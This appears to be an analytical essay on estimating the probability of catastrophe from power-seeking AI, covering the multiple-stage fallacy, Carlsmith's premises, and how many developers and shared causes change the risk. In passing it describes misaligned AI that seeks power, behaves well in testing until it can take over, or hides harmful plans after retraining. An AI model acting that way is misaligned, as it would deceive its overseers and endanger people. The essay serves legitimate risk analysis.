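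Yudkowsky wrote that he had never reasoned this way and advised others not to. His worst example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, freezing people who have died in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made each probability conditional on everything before it going well. For instance, he gave little weight to the worry that simulating a frozen brain would cost too much, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He knew of no other route with a significant chance of working. He also wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up, so he was not a motivated sceptic.

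He did accept that it is very hard to imagine a series of surprises and then reason as if they had happened, and he called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. Another reader gave a good example from his own estimate. If cryonics succeeded in getting people frozen and keeping them frozen, against Kaufman's expectations, the most likely explanation might be that it had become large and popular, which would also make most of the later obstacles smaller.

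More broadly, Kaufman argued that two examples, his and Silver's, can't show that the method usually fails. Businesses often use it to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a purchase. They estimate the share who get past each step and multiply, which he thought works a lot better than guessing the overall share directly. A commenter who took part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters there used the method all the time. Both pieces of evidence come from fields where people can check their estimates against results and the steps are usually familiar, neither of which is true of AI catastrophe.

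Carlsmith replied to Soares that some arguments really are conjunctive. His example was the prediction that next New Year's Day a certain person will be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. Multiplying the probabilities of the parts is the right way to judge that prediction, and the tiny result is correct. Other arguments look conjunctive only because somebody has split them up. Carlsmith thought an argument should be divided so that it shows as much "true conjunctiveness" as it has, and no more. He thought three premises were close to the minimum for AI risk: AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail and die as a result. Reasonable people can be unsure about each of those for different reasons, so he rejected the charge that three stages stretch the argument artificially.

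Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and others are not, but he still thought Carlsmith's numbers were far too low, partly because of how Carlsmith had divided the problem. Arguments made up of many alternative routes can instead give too high a number. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* treats this error as the reverse of the one Yudkowsky described.

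### Correlated ratings among Carlsmith's reviewers

A 2023 post on the discussion site LessWrong examined which of the errors matters most. Its author thought people overstate the importance of neglected routes to catastrophe, and agreed with Carlsmith that few catastrophes would bypass his premises. The exception was Alignment Difficulty, because a large network of AI systems might behave dangerously even if each one were aligned. The author thought the serious error was underestimating how strongly the stages are correlated.

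The post gives two reasons for this. First, the same habits of thought influence several ratings. A person who expects technology to advance in sudden jumps will tend to think both that alignment is hard and that a misaligned system could take over. Even when that person imagines being wrong about the early stages, it is hard to set aside the habit that caused the mistake. Second, people usually make these estimates because somebody disagrees with them, and each stage that goes the other side's way is evidence that the other side understands the matter better. The post compares this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft, then Walmart, then Pfizer. The trader should then hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even if the reasons for that bet are unrelated to the earlier ones.

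As evidence, the author used ratings from reviewers of Carlsmith's report. Open Philanthropy had solicited the reviews, and Carlsmith published them in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Reviewers who gave a high probability to one stage tended to give high probabilities to others. Ratings for Alignment Difficulty correlated with those for Disempowerment, and ratings for Incentives correlated with those for Power-Seeking.

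This is weak evidence from about ten people, and the author said it deserved almost no trust. Soares had rated only three stages, so the author filled in the rest, which made Soares's estimates high at every stage. Another reviewer, Thorstad, gave 0.1 per cent for Alignment Difficulty and 0.5 per cent for Disempowerment, and two numbers so close to zero have a large effect on the correlation. On the author's scale, which spreads out very high and very low probabilities, the correlation between those two stages is about 0.9 (the maximum is 1), or about 0.7 without Soares and Thorstad.

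A correlation between different people's ratings doesn't show that any of them updated too little. A reviewer may give every stage a high rating because she has good reasons at every stage.

The ratings show how combining different people's views stage by stage can give too low a number. Nine of the twelve reviewers in the table gave a definite figure for all six premises. Averaging the nine answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6 per cent. Multiplying each reviewer's own six figures and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2 per cent. Someone who thinks each reviewer is equally likely to be right should believe the higher number. The lower one comes from treating worry about one stage as unrelated to worry about the next, which is the same mistake as continuing to use 50 per cent for the jars. Two reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, contribute almost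 three quarters of the higher figure, so a different choice of reviewers could have changed it a great deal.

Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44 per cent, but he gave 65 per cent as his overall estimate. The table lists worries about the multiple-stage fallacy among his objections, along with an argument for giving some weight to pessimists' views. It does not show how much of the 21-point difference comes from each.

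Nobody in this debate has compared a large set of old step-by-step forecasts with what happened. In 2016, Kaufman asked readers for more examples of the method succeeding or failing. Seven years later, the LessWrong post reported often seeing the claim that the method gives low answers in practice, but not seeing good evidence for it.

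## Whether the steps already cover every developer

The many-actors argument depends on its "Rated for one" premise, the claim that estimators judge each stage as if it concerned one typical or leading developer. Readers can check this by seeing whether each stage, as Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog wrote it, is about one developer, at least one, or every developer.

Suppose the owner of an office with five outside doors worries about burglars. Unlike "the front door is unlocked," the claim "some door is unlocked" already covers all five doors, so an owner who has estimated its probability should not raise the estimate again to account for the number of doors. "The office is locked" is true only if all five doors are locked. The invention of a better lock makes the office safe only once every door has one.

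Some steps in estimates of AI risk already cover every developer. "Some system seeks power" does, because it is true if any developer's system seeks power. "We solve alignment" does only if "we" means everybody who builds a dangerous system. The opposite of "some system fails" is "no system fails anywhere", so an estimator who gives the first 65 per cent has given the second 35 per cent. It often helps to ask whether the reasons offered for the 35 per cent apply to every developer.

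### Carlsmith's wording

The charge that Carlsmith considered only one developer fails on the wording of his six premises, none of which is about a single developer. Possibility is true once anyone can build APS systems at an affordable price. Power-Seeking is about "some deployed APS systems", whoever deployed them, and its trillion-dollar damage threshold applies to what they do "collectively". If the systems of two hundred firms did $10 billion of damage per firm, Power-Seeking would be true even though no firm came near the threshold alone. Disempowerment also counts the power-seeking of all the systems "in aggregate", and Catastrophe is about the value of an outcome that everyone shares.

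Carlsmith also had careless developers in mind when he discussed the stages. In his report's section on the number of actors, he argues that once some can build APS systems, more and more will become able to, unless people work to prevent it. Even if many are careful, some probably won't be. One may trust its system too much, another may care more about profit or power than about harm to society, and another may face no regulator or lawsuit that would restrain it. He compares this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win the auction. He adds that developers who spend less on safety may improve their systems faster, so the least careful developers would have the most powerful systems, although more responsible developers may also have more money and talent.

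A critic could fairly argue that Carlsmith's 65 per cent for Power-Seeking is too low. It leaves a 35 per cent chance that all the APS systems deployed anywhere by 2070 do less than a trillion dollars of unintended damage in total, even though alignment is hard and the incentives are strong. He didn't go higher because smaller accidents would give warning and such a mistake would be expensive. Those are good reasons to expect care from a typical developer, but weaker reasons to expect it from all of them. Carlsmith himself found it plausible that, at some point, nearly all the responsible actors will know that certain systems are dangerous and other people will use them anyway.

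Two considerations support an estimate well below 100 percent. First, the threshold is high. If a careless developer's system does $50 billion of damage before somebody stops it, that is not enough to satisfy the stage. Second, even a very irresponsible developer will probably test a system extensively before deploying it, because a system that visibly misbehaves is of little use to anybody. Testing offers no protection, though, against a system that behaves well until it has a chance to gain power.

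The 60 per cent chance that people prevent Disempowerment has better support of this kind. Carlsmith thought a frightening failure could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements or bans on certain systems. Such measures restrain developers who would not restrain themselves, but they would have to reach nearly all of those developers. He also warned that people who pay extra for safe systems may be at a disadvantage against those who don't.

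### The 80 per cent for Incentives

The incentives step is harder to classify. In his chapter on it, Carlsmith asks whether the relevant actors would have strong incentives to build APS systems, "especially on a widespread scale". That is a claim about developers in general, so one eccentric builder would not make it true.

In an online discussion, Yudkowsky described Carlsmith's estimate as giving only an 80 per cent chance that anybody would even try to build agentic AI, meaning AI that pursues goals by making and carrying out plans. Such an estimate would clearly have overlooked how many developers there are, since only one company would have to try. Other participants replied that the premise behind this figure is about strong incentives, not about whether somebody tries. The premise also concerns APS systems, a much narrower class than agentic AI. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

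One of the people who corrected him still thought that Carlsmith had committed the multiple-stage fallacy, since AI could easily take over without strong incentives to build APS systems in particular. This participant put the premise itself at 90 or perhaps 95 per cent. Another offered to bet that it was more likely than that, suggesting that spending of more than $1 billion a year should count as a strong incentive. The first replied that "strong" meant something much larger, and that the question was what people would want by the time APS systems were feasible. By then, some other kind of AI that narrowly misses the definition might be more competitive, or might already have automated most of the economy.

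Carlsmith's own doubt, that specialised systems might do the work instead, is similar, because if those systems were better, they would be better for nearly everybody. He also defines incentives broadly. If people will pay for tables, and the cheapest way to make tables is out of flammable wood, he says there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Developers likewise have an incentive to build APS systems if those are the cheapest means to something else they want. This makes the premise easier to satisfy and favours a probability above his 80 per cent, but raising it to 95 would increase his total only from 5.1 to 6.1 per cent.

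### How hard alignment has to be

Taken as a question about technology, Alignment Difficulty has much the same answer for every developer.

But in Soares's argument, rivals set a deadline, which changes how hard alignment has to be before people fail at it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he wrote that alignment need not be "all that hard" for the premise to be true enough to kill everyone, as long as it takes longer than the deadline allows.

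Suppose the first team needs another three years to align its system. If nobody else can build one for ten years, the problem only causes a delay, but if a rival will deploy a misaligned system in one year, it causes a catastrophe. The team's deadline depends on the fastest follower who won't wait. If such followers are six, four and one years behind, the team has one year. Another follower could shorten that time but never lengthen it.

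A deadline can greatly reduce the odds of success even if the difficulty is moderate. If the work is equally likely to take any amount of time up to five years, a team with four years has an 80 per cent chance of finishing, and a team with one year has a 20 per cent chance. Someone who rates Alignment Difficulty by imagining a team with no deadline will therefore give too low a number, unless a later step in the estimate accounts for the deadline.

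Soares thought that rivals also weaken the condition that a misaligned system must look attractive. He expected developers to feel so pressured that it would hardly matter how good the system looked. In one of his examples, an AI draws up plans to kill all humans, and the team retrains it until it no longer seems to be doing so, despite warnings that the retraining only hides the behaviour. Carlsmith doubted this example because he thought the heads of the leading AI companies would react much more strongly if they saw such a plan. He was less sure about subtler signs, and said that the reaction would also depend on how the companies were racing each other.

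On the deadline, Carlsmith expected significant delays between a system's development and its large-scale use. His examples were self-driving cars and the slow adoption of electricity, and he did not think a military would give control of its nuclear weapons to the first advanced AI it obtained. He attributed the delays mainly to regulation, bureaucracy, slow adoption and fear of new technology, and did not assume that everybody would be responsible about alignment. This is the right kind of reply to Soares, because such obstacles slow careless developers too. They would do least to slow a developer that needs neither customers nor permission, such as the state with the stolen code in another of Soares's examples.

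In the six-stage version, the chance that somebody deploys a misaligned system belongs to Power-Seeking. Anyone who accepts Soares's point and raises both Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking because a rival will deploy early would count the rival twice. Soares avoided this problem in his main estimate by using the three-stage version, which puts everything after alignment into one stage. His 95 per cent for the alignment stage does not rest on rivals alone. He also compared the hope that alignment will be easy to a programmer's hope that his code won't have bugs.

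The many-actors argument is strongest in the 31 in every 100 worlds where Alignment Difficulty is false, because Carlsmith's product counts no catastrophes in them. But "not much harder" can still mean some extra work, and one developer among many might skip it. Carlsmith counted such cases among the exceptions to his premises, and he thought the exceptions accounted for well under half of the risk. Every 10 percentage points of catastrophe risk in those worlds would add about 3 points to his total.

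### A solution that every developer has to use

Bentham's Bulldog lists things that could prevent the catastrophe, so each has to work for every developer. His short descriptions mostly leave it unclear whether they do. Harms rewrote the five stages in more detail and reports that Bentham's Bulldog agreed the new version was accurate.

In that version, present methods succeed if "the large majority" of the AIs able to seize power end up aligned, so that they pose no existential threat. A few could still be misaligned, and the threat disappears only if those are too weak to do much harm or somebody contains them. The 70 per cent for this stage therefore has to cover both that present methods usually work and that the exceptions are weak or contained.

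The next stage, in which "we're able to solve alignment" by better methods, also gets 70 per cent. Harms points out that a solution has to arrive in time and that developers have to put it into "every AI that matters". If using it reduces speed or performance at all, competition may keep developers from adopting it. (People in the field call this loss an alignment tax.) The version that the blogger accepted requires the creators of the AIs to choose to use the new methods. So researchers must find the methods, the relevant developers must adopt them, and the methods must work. If these three parts are equally likely, each conditional on the ones before, each must have a probability of about 89 per cent to give 70 per cent overall.

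Nearly all of the blogger's nine reasons for optimism are about whether methods can work. They include staged situations that tempt a misaligned AI to reveal itself, and AI lie detectors. None of them explains why a careless developer would use these tools. He agreed with Harms after he had published the 70 per cent, so his agreement shows what he takes the stage to mean, but not that he allowed for adoption when he chose the number. This is the best evidence for the "Rated for one" premise, although the blogger seems to have been thinking more of the research field as a whole than of one company.

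Still, careless developers might adopt some solutions out of self-interest. Carlsmith observes that if companies can't give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, they will probably struggle to sell the robots, rather than sell lots of robots that kill people's cats. A method that makes a product more useful would spread even among developers who don't care about safety, but this is much less likely for a method that only prevents misbehaviour customers wouldn't see until it was too late.

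### A shutdown that has to hold everywhere

The blogger gives a 60 per cent chance to the fourth stage, in which near-misses lead people to shut the technology down. The version he accepted from Harms explicitly requires a worldwide ban that slows progress until researchers have solved alignment. Harms counts five conditions for this. The AI must be frightening, people must notice, they must unite to stop it, they must win, and they must then ban, more or less permanently, a technology that already exists. Harms points out that, by the blogger's own arithmetic, five conditions at 80 per cent each give only about a third. Each would need to be about 90 per cent likely for the combined chance to reach 60 per cent.

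Harms uses the method he criticises elsewhere in the same essay, and his conditions are not independent. If an AI is alarming enough to unite governments, people have already noticed it, and governments that have united against it are more likely to agree on a lasting ban. So a third is not obviously a better estimate than 60 per cent. His stronger point is that a shutdown has to cover everyone, which complicates the blogger's main precedent, the retreat from nuclear power after Chernobyl. Some countries cut back while others kept building. A partial retreat still helps with reactor accidents, because halving the number of reactors roughly halves the number of accidents. But if one misaligned AI can cause the whole catastrophe, halting half the world's laboratories may only postpone it.

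Harms says the blogger told him that the smallest sufficient warning might be the first time an AI commits a murder or engages in a long-running criminal enterprise. In his review, the blogger relied on larger events, such as an AI taking over a city. He also argued that the weak response to COVID-19 is a poor guide, because banning a new technology that has visibly killed millions is a simpler demand than tightening the rules for laboratories that must exist anyway. Harms thinks governments would be more likely to close civilian projects and spend heavily on their own.

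Harms also doubts that Marc Andreessen, a prominent technology investor, would ever be worried enough to want a global ban. But a ban doesn't need the consent of every investor or company, only that every government with capable developers on its territory enforce it or yield to others that do. There are far fewer such governments, though a single refusal could still defeat the ban.

### Which stages can differ between developers

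A stage can cover every developer and still depend on facts that differ from one developer to the next. A shared stage is either true for every developer or false for every developer, as when five office doors all have the same faulty lock. An actor-specific stage can turn out differently for each developer, as when five people are each responsible for locking one door. Extra developers add risk mainly through actor-specific stages and the actor-specific parts of mixed ones. The table classifies the eleven stages of the two estimates. Carlsmith's stages are things that must happen for the catastrophe to occur, and the blogger's are things that could prevent it.

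| Stage | Whom it covers | Type | Reason | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Carlsmith:** Possibility | At least one developer | Mostly shared | Knowledge and hardware tend to spread | At first, only the richest developers may be able to afford APS systems |
| Incentives | Developers in general | Mostly shared | If APS systems are the best tool for a job, they are so for nearly everyone | A state seeking military advantage, or a curious scientist, may go ahead without a wide market |
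| Alignment Difficulty | No particular developer | Mostly shared | The technical problem is the same for all | Developers differ in how much time they have and in how they use their systems |
| Power-Seeking | At least one system, with all damage added together | Actor-specific | Care, beliefs and regulation vary | Developers who rely on the same flawed method may fail together |
| Disempowerment | All systems together | Mostly shared | There is one world, and its response succeeds or fails as a whole | How far the damage spreads may depend on whose system failed and what it controlled |
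| Catastrophe | Everyone | Shared | The value of the outcome does not depend on who caused it | None |
| **Bentham's Bulldog:** Nobody builds superintelligent agents | Every developer | Mixed | A technical dead end would stop everyone, but restraint is each developer's choice | An enforced global ban would turn restraint into a shared fact |
| Present methods align AI by default | A large majority of systems | Mostly shared | Developers train their models in similar ways | Some may change the methods or cut corners |
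| Better methods solve alignment | Every AI that matters | Mixed | Discovery is shared, but adoption is actor-specific | Even careless developers may adopt a method that is cheap and improves the product |
| People shut the technology down | Every country with capable developers | Mixed | A frightening event is news to everyone, but each government decides how to respond | A few powerful states might be able to impose a ban on the rest |
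| AI cannot kill or disempower everyone | Every AI system | Mostly shared | The limits of technology apply to all systems | One developer's AI may have more money, machines or human help than another's |

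## Counting many developers without counting shared causes twice

How much risk extra developers add through the actor-specific stages depends on how many there are, how likely each is to fail, and whether they tend to fail in the same circumstances. If twenty developers each have a 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails can be anywhere from 5 per cent, if they all fail in the same circumstances, to 100 per cent, if no two do.

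### The chance that at least one developer fails

Suppose *n* developers each have a probability *p* of deploying a system that fails badly. As with the leaking windows, if the developers are independent, meaning that the fate of one is no guide to the fate of the others, all *n* avoid failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case, at least one fails:

P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

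With 20 developers at 5 per cent each, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

Now suppose that alignment is either easy or hard, with a 20 per cent chance that it is hard. If it is easy, nobody fails. If it is hard, each developer has a 25 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. Each developer's overall chance of failure is still 20% × 25% = 5%. But the chance that at least one of the 20 developers fails is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.75²⁰), or about 20 per cent, because in the 80 per cent of cases where alignment is easy, the number of developers makes no difference.

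In the extreme case, all 20 developers rely on the same training method, which has a 5 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw. Either they all fail or none does, so the chance of at least one failure is 5 per cent.

| How the 20 failures are related | Chance that at least one developer fails | Average number of failures when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 1.6 |
| Possible only if alignment is hard | 20% | 5 |
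| All fail or none does | 5% | 20 |

In every row, the expected number of failures is one, because 20 × 5% = 1. Correlation concentrates these failures in fewer possible outcomes. If one failure is enough for catastrophe, additional failures in the same outcome do no further harm, so correlation lowers the risk. Twenty developers who can fail only if alignment is hard are about as dangerous as four or five independent ones.

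However the failures are related, the chance that at least one developer fails is no lower than the highest individual chance and no higher than the sum of the individual chances (or 100 per cent, if the sum is larger). For 20 developers at 5 per cent each, the limits are 5 and 100 per cent. The total would reach 100 per cent if only one of the 20 firms could obtain enough chips to build the system, each was equally likely to get them, and whichever did was certain to fail. Each firm would then have a 5 per cent chance of failing, but one of them would certainly fail. The total can therefore be higher than it would be if the failures were independent. Shared causes make it lower, though, and in AI they are easier to think of than causes that make one developer's failure prevent another's.

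To allow for a shared cause, one calculates the risk separately for each state the world might be in, and then takes the average, weighted by how likely each state is:

P(at least one fails) = the sum, over all possible worlds, of P(world) × [1 − (1 − p in that world)ⁿ]

This method works if the developers are independent within each world. If they also share a cause of failure, such as a supplier or a regulator, one has to divide the worlds further. As the number of developers grows, the total approaches the probability that the world is one where failure is possible. In the example with hard and easy alignment, going from 20 developers to 1,000 raises the total only from 19.9 to 20 per cent. If the developers were fully independent, it would rise from 64 per cent to near certainty.

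Shared causes also change what people can learn from a good safety record. Suppose ten developers deploy their systems and nothing goes wrong. If the developers are independent, the eleventh still has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If failure is possible only when alignment is hard, ten successes reduce the probability that it is hard from 20 per cent to 1.4 per cent, and the eleventh developer's risk falls to about 0.35 per cent. The ten successes are much weaker evidence if later systems differ from the early ones in ways that matter, for example if alignment methods work on weak systems but fail on strong ones.

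What *n* counts also matters. A million copies of one model share any flaws it has, so they are much closer to one trial than to a million, though they meet different situations. Companies that train their models in similar ways are somewhere in between.

### Adding the stages

An estimate with both shared and actor-specific stages needs both rules of probability. One multiplies the shared stages once, and applies the at-least-one formula only to the actor-specific part. The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic:

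- Dangerous AI is feasible: 90 per cent.
- Alignment is hard, if dangerous AI is feasible: 40 per cent.
- A given developer is careless, if both of these are true: 25 per cent.
- One failure is decisive, meaning that nobody can contain it, if all of these are true: 50 per cent.

With one developer, the risk is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 4.5 per cent.

In 1,000 imagined worlds with ten developers each, dangerous AI is feasible in 900. Alignment is also hard in 360 of those, and one failure would be decisive in 180 of those 360. In the other 820 worlds, no developer can cause the catastrophe, however careless. In the 180, if each developer independently has a 25 per cent chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94 per cent. So the catastrophe happens in about 170 of the 1,000 worlds, or 17 per cent.

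Carelessness may itself have a shared cause. Suppose that half the time governments regulate strictly, and each developer has a 5 per cent chance of being careless. The other half of the time there is an open race, and each has a 45 per cent chance. The average is still 25 per cent. The chance that at least one of ten developers is careless is 40 per cent under strict regulation and 99.7 per cent in a race. These average to 70 per cent, which makes the overall risk 12.6 per cent. Regulation lowers the risk by more than the race raises it, because at least one careless developer was already nearly certain when each had a 25 per cent chance.

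Ten developers on one planet face the same physics and the same alignment problem, so if alignment is easy for one, it is easy for the others too. Putting the complete 4.5 per cent into the formula double-counts these shared causes, because it treats whether alignment is hard as a separate question for each developer. The result, 1 − 0.955¹⁰ or 36.9 per cent, is the chance of losing at least one of ten separate planets with one developer each. It assumes that whether dangerous AI is feasible, whether alignment is hard and whether one failure is decisive are settled independently on each planet.

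| Number of developers | Formula applied only to carelessness | Carelessness has a shared cause | Formula wrongly applied to the whole product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 7.2% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 13.7% | 10.6% | 20.6% |
| 10 | 17.0% | 12.6% | 36.9% |
| 20 | 17.9% | 14.8% | 60.2% |
| 100 | 18.0% | 17.9% | 99.0% |

With two developers, the mistake is hard to notice. With a hundred, it gives a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe, but the true figure can't exceed 18 per cent, the product of the three shared stages (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5), however many developers there are. It also can't be lower than the one-developer figure of 4.5 per cent, which is the answer if the developers are all careless together or not at all. Someone who keeps the one-developer figure because all developers are in the same position is therefore also assuming an extreme case.

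The cap depends on which stages the developers share. The calculation above treats whether one failure is decisive as a fact about the world, such as whether attack is easier than defence. If it instead varies from failure to failure, each developer has its own 25% × 50% = 12.5% chance of causing a decisive one. With ten independent developers, the risk is then 0.36 × (1 − 0.875¹⁰), or 26.5 per cent, and the cap rises to 36 per cent.

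The table also assumes that developers are equally careless on average however many there are. Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt this. Safety work slows a developer down, so a rival who takes risks puts pressure on the others to take them too, which may lead the rival to take even more. If a developer with no rivals had only a 10 per cent chance of being careless, and competition among ten developers raised each one's chance to 25 per cent, the risk would rise from 1.8 per cent with one developer to 17 per cent with ten. The number of developers would then matter more than the first column suggests, but the cap would be the same.

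### How far the published estimates could rise

The same reasoning shows how much the many-actors argument could add to a published estimate. If we assume there are so many developers that one is sure to get past any stage a careless developer might, we can set the probability of each such stage to 100 per cent and leave the shared stages unchanged.

In Carlsmith's estimate, the stages that having many developers would most plausibly make more likely are Incentives, since someone may build APS systems without a strong reason, and Power-Seeking, since only some developers need to deploy misaligned systems. Setting both to 100 per cent gives 65% × 40% × 40% × 95%, or about 10 per cent, roughly double his own figure of 5 per cent. Disempowerment depends mostly on causes the developers share, but a critic might say that with enough failures, one will eventually get past every defence. Setting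 that stage to 100 per cent as well gives about 25 per cent.

Bentham's Bulldog's estimate could rise more. If better alignment methods offer no protection because some developers won't use them, and a shutdown offers none because some country won't join it, the estimate becomes 90% × 30% × 80%, or about 22%.

| Estimate | Stages treated as no obstacle | Published total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
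| Carlsmith | Incentives, Power-Seeking | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| Carlsmith | Incentives, Power-Seeking, Disempowerment | 5.1% | 24.7% |
| Bentham's Bulldog | Better methods, shutdown | 2.6% | 21.6% |
| Bentham's Bulldog | Present methods, better methods, shutdown | 2.6% | 72% |

The last row is for someone who takes Harms's point about a single power-hungry system very seriously. If one such exception among many aligned systems is always enough, then the 70 per cent chance that most systems turn out well is no protection either. The only stages left are whether anyone builds superintelligent agents and whether those agents can defeat humanity. This claim is much stronger than saying that some developers are careless, since it means that even careful developers using present methods will produce a fatal exception, or that a careless one always will.

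These caps assume that the estimators' figures for the remaining stages are right, that those stages are completely shared, and that no catastrophe comes from outside them. A critic who thinks Carlsmith's 40 per cent for Alignment Difficulty is too low can get a total above 25 per cent, but has to argue about how hard alignment is. The number of developers helps with that argument only through the deadline that rivals impose. Carlsmith's 5 per cent also leaves out the worlds where aligned systems are not much harder to build than misaligned ones, and any risk there adds to the cap.

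The caps also assume that the remaining figures stay the same when the others are raised to 100 per cent, and some of them probably wouldn't. In the short version of his argument, which has no stage for incentives, Carlsmith gives Alignment Difficulty 35 per cent instead of 40, because he thinks a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy without strong incentives. With 35 per cent, the two caps fall to about 9 and 22 per cent. Similarly, if the trillion dollars of damage happened only because one unusually reckless firm got through while everyone else was careful, the world may be better able to recover than his 40 per cent for Disempowerment implies.

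Carlsmith's estimate can also be double-counted in a second way. His 65 per cent for Power-Seeking is already the chance that *some* deployed systems do great damage. Putting it into the formula for ten developers would give 99.997 per cent, but that counts each developer twice, once in his figure and once in the exponent. The formula can instead be run backwards to find what his figure implies about each developer. If there are ten independent developers, and any one of them could do the trillion dollars of damage alone, 65 per cent means that each has about a 10 per cent chance of doing so. With 20 developers, each has about a 5 per cent chance. If their failures are correlated, the figure for each must be higher.

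The critic can then ask whether 10 per cent is too low for a typical developer, given that APS systems are feasible, the incentives are strong and alignment is hard. If 25 per cent is more realistic, Power-Seeking rises from 65 to 94 per cent, and Carlsmith's total from 5.1 to 7.5 per cent.

Most critics would also not go nearly as high as the blogger's cap, which assumes that a careless developer will always undo the protection from better methods and a shutdown. If having many developers only halves the protection from each, to 35 per cent for better methods and 30 per cent for a shutdown, his total is 9.8 per cent. That is almost four times his published figure, and a bigger change than the same critic could make to Carlsmith's estimate by raising Incentives and Power-Seeking.

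### One estimate for all projects

The forum post *ai doom is not only disjunctive* combines stages with many developers directly. Its author, who labels the argument speculative, gives four conditions under which an AGI project would cause catastrophe, and estimates each for the first project:

- The system pursues goals in a way that gives it a reason to take over: 35 per cent.
- Its developers fail to align it: 25 per cent.
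- It gets access to resources in the real world: 75 per cent.
- It is powerful enough to take over: 80 per cent.

The product is 5.25 per cent. The author puts the risk over all projects ever undertaken at about 25 per cent. There will probably be very many projects, and each is another chance to fail, although their outcomes are "highly correlated".

The post doesn't show how it gets from 5.25 per cent to 25 per cent. If projects were independent and equally risky, five or six would be enough to reach 25 per cent, and 20 would give 66 per cent. So 25 per cent for a very large number of projects makes sense only if their failures are strongly correlated, the risk falls from one project to the next, or both. The author expects both. The post predicts that developers will improve at monitoring, and that practice and help from earlier, aligned systems will make them better at alignment.

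Even if projects fail independently, the total risk can stay well below certainty if the risk per project falls fast enough. If the first project carries a 5.25 per cent risk and each later one carries a fifth less than the one before, an endless series of independent projects has a total risk of about 23 per cent. So endless attempts make it certain that "eventually someone will get it wrong" only if the risk per attempt doesn't shrink too fast.

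The author's reasons for expecting the risk to fall apply best to a company that has already aligned one system and can learn from it. The author acknowledges that they are weaker for newcomers. If the first project is likely to go well, the author thinks, most of the danger comes from alignment methods that stop working on more powerful systems, or from other developers, who are likely to be much less cautious than the specialised laboratories. Limiting the spread of the technology therefore matters more than it would if the outcome depended only on the first project.

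Shared causes affect this estimate too. If the first condition, that AGI systems have a reason to take over, were a single fact about the technology, the total could not exceed the 35 per cent assigned to that condition. A total of 25 per cent would then mean that catastrophe occurs in five out of seven worlds where the condition is true. But the author expects the condition to become slightly more likely over time, so doesn't treat it as a fixed fact.

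### The objection from shared causes

The double-counting objection is that treating each developer as a separate route to catastrophe counts the same underlying causes more than once. A version of it came up in an online discussion of why there are so few quantitative models of AI risk. Some participants thought that Carlsmith's model was unusually conjunctive and that the risk comes from many alternative routes. But one of them asked how anyone would combine those routes into a total, since they can't be treated as independent, and working out the conditional probability of each seemed difficult and perhaps not useful.

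The participant was thinking more of kinds of disaster than of developers, but the difficulty is the same. The objection is right about the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ when it is applied to complete routes. One can still estimate the risk from many routes, because the upper and lower limits hold without independence, and one can often list a few shared causes and work out the risk under each. Doing this in the example with regulation and a race took two extra numbers.

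Another participant replied that critics of conjunctive models who think the risk is disjunctive should publish a model of their own instead of arguing that multiplying stages is inherently biased. This is fair, since building a model would require them to decide how the routes are related. The 25 per cent in the forum post is a guess about that relationship.

Carlsmith expects that if there are more developers, some will be careless, but he also writes that the safety of their systems can be correlated even if they don't coordinate, and he names the ease of alignment as one cause. The worked estimate has the same structure, with one stage for the difficulty all developers share and another for how careful each developer is. Carlsmith doesn't say how he weighed the two when he chose 65 per cent.

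Correlation among developers can also be a concern. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that if essential institutions depend on the same models, infrastructure or decision processes, their failures may be correlated, which is one way local errors could have much wider consequences.

Whether they are right to worry depends on how many failures a catastrophe requires. Suppose that one failure is harmless, because everyone else can contain it, but that five or more among the 20 developers would overwhelm the response. The three cases from the first table now come out very differently:

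| How the 20 failures are related | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 0.3% |
| Possible only if alignment is hard | 20% | 11.7% |
| All fail or none does | 5% | 5% |

Independent failures are more dangerous than failures with a shared cause if one failure is enough for catastrophe, but less dangerous if it takes five. Carlsmith describes a catastrophe of the second kind, in which the misbehaviour of many systems adds up to disaster although no single system or deployment causes it. So the reply that developers share causes of failure lowers the risk estimate only for people who accept the "One is enough" premise. People who doubt that premise, and expect that a single rogue system could be contained, should worry more about shared flaws than about a lone reckless company.

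Sienicki and Sienicki give no overall probability. They distinguish misaligned AI from harmful use, failures within organisations and competitive pressure, and they reject any single equation that multiplies factors such as capability, autonomy and access, because it would hide the differences between these routes. They also say that any claim about overall risk requires first examining both alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities. Leaving out alternative routes makes the total too low. Leaving out shared vulnerabilities can make it too high if one failure is enough to cause the harm, or too low if several failures must happen together.

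### Why both sides appeal to correlation

Critics of low estimates say that the stages are correlated, so the true product is higher than it looks. Defenders say that the developers are correlated, so the chance that at least one of them fails is lower than it looks. Both can be right. For any two events,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

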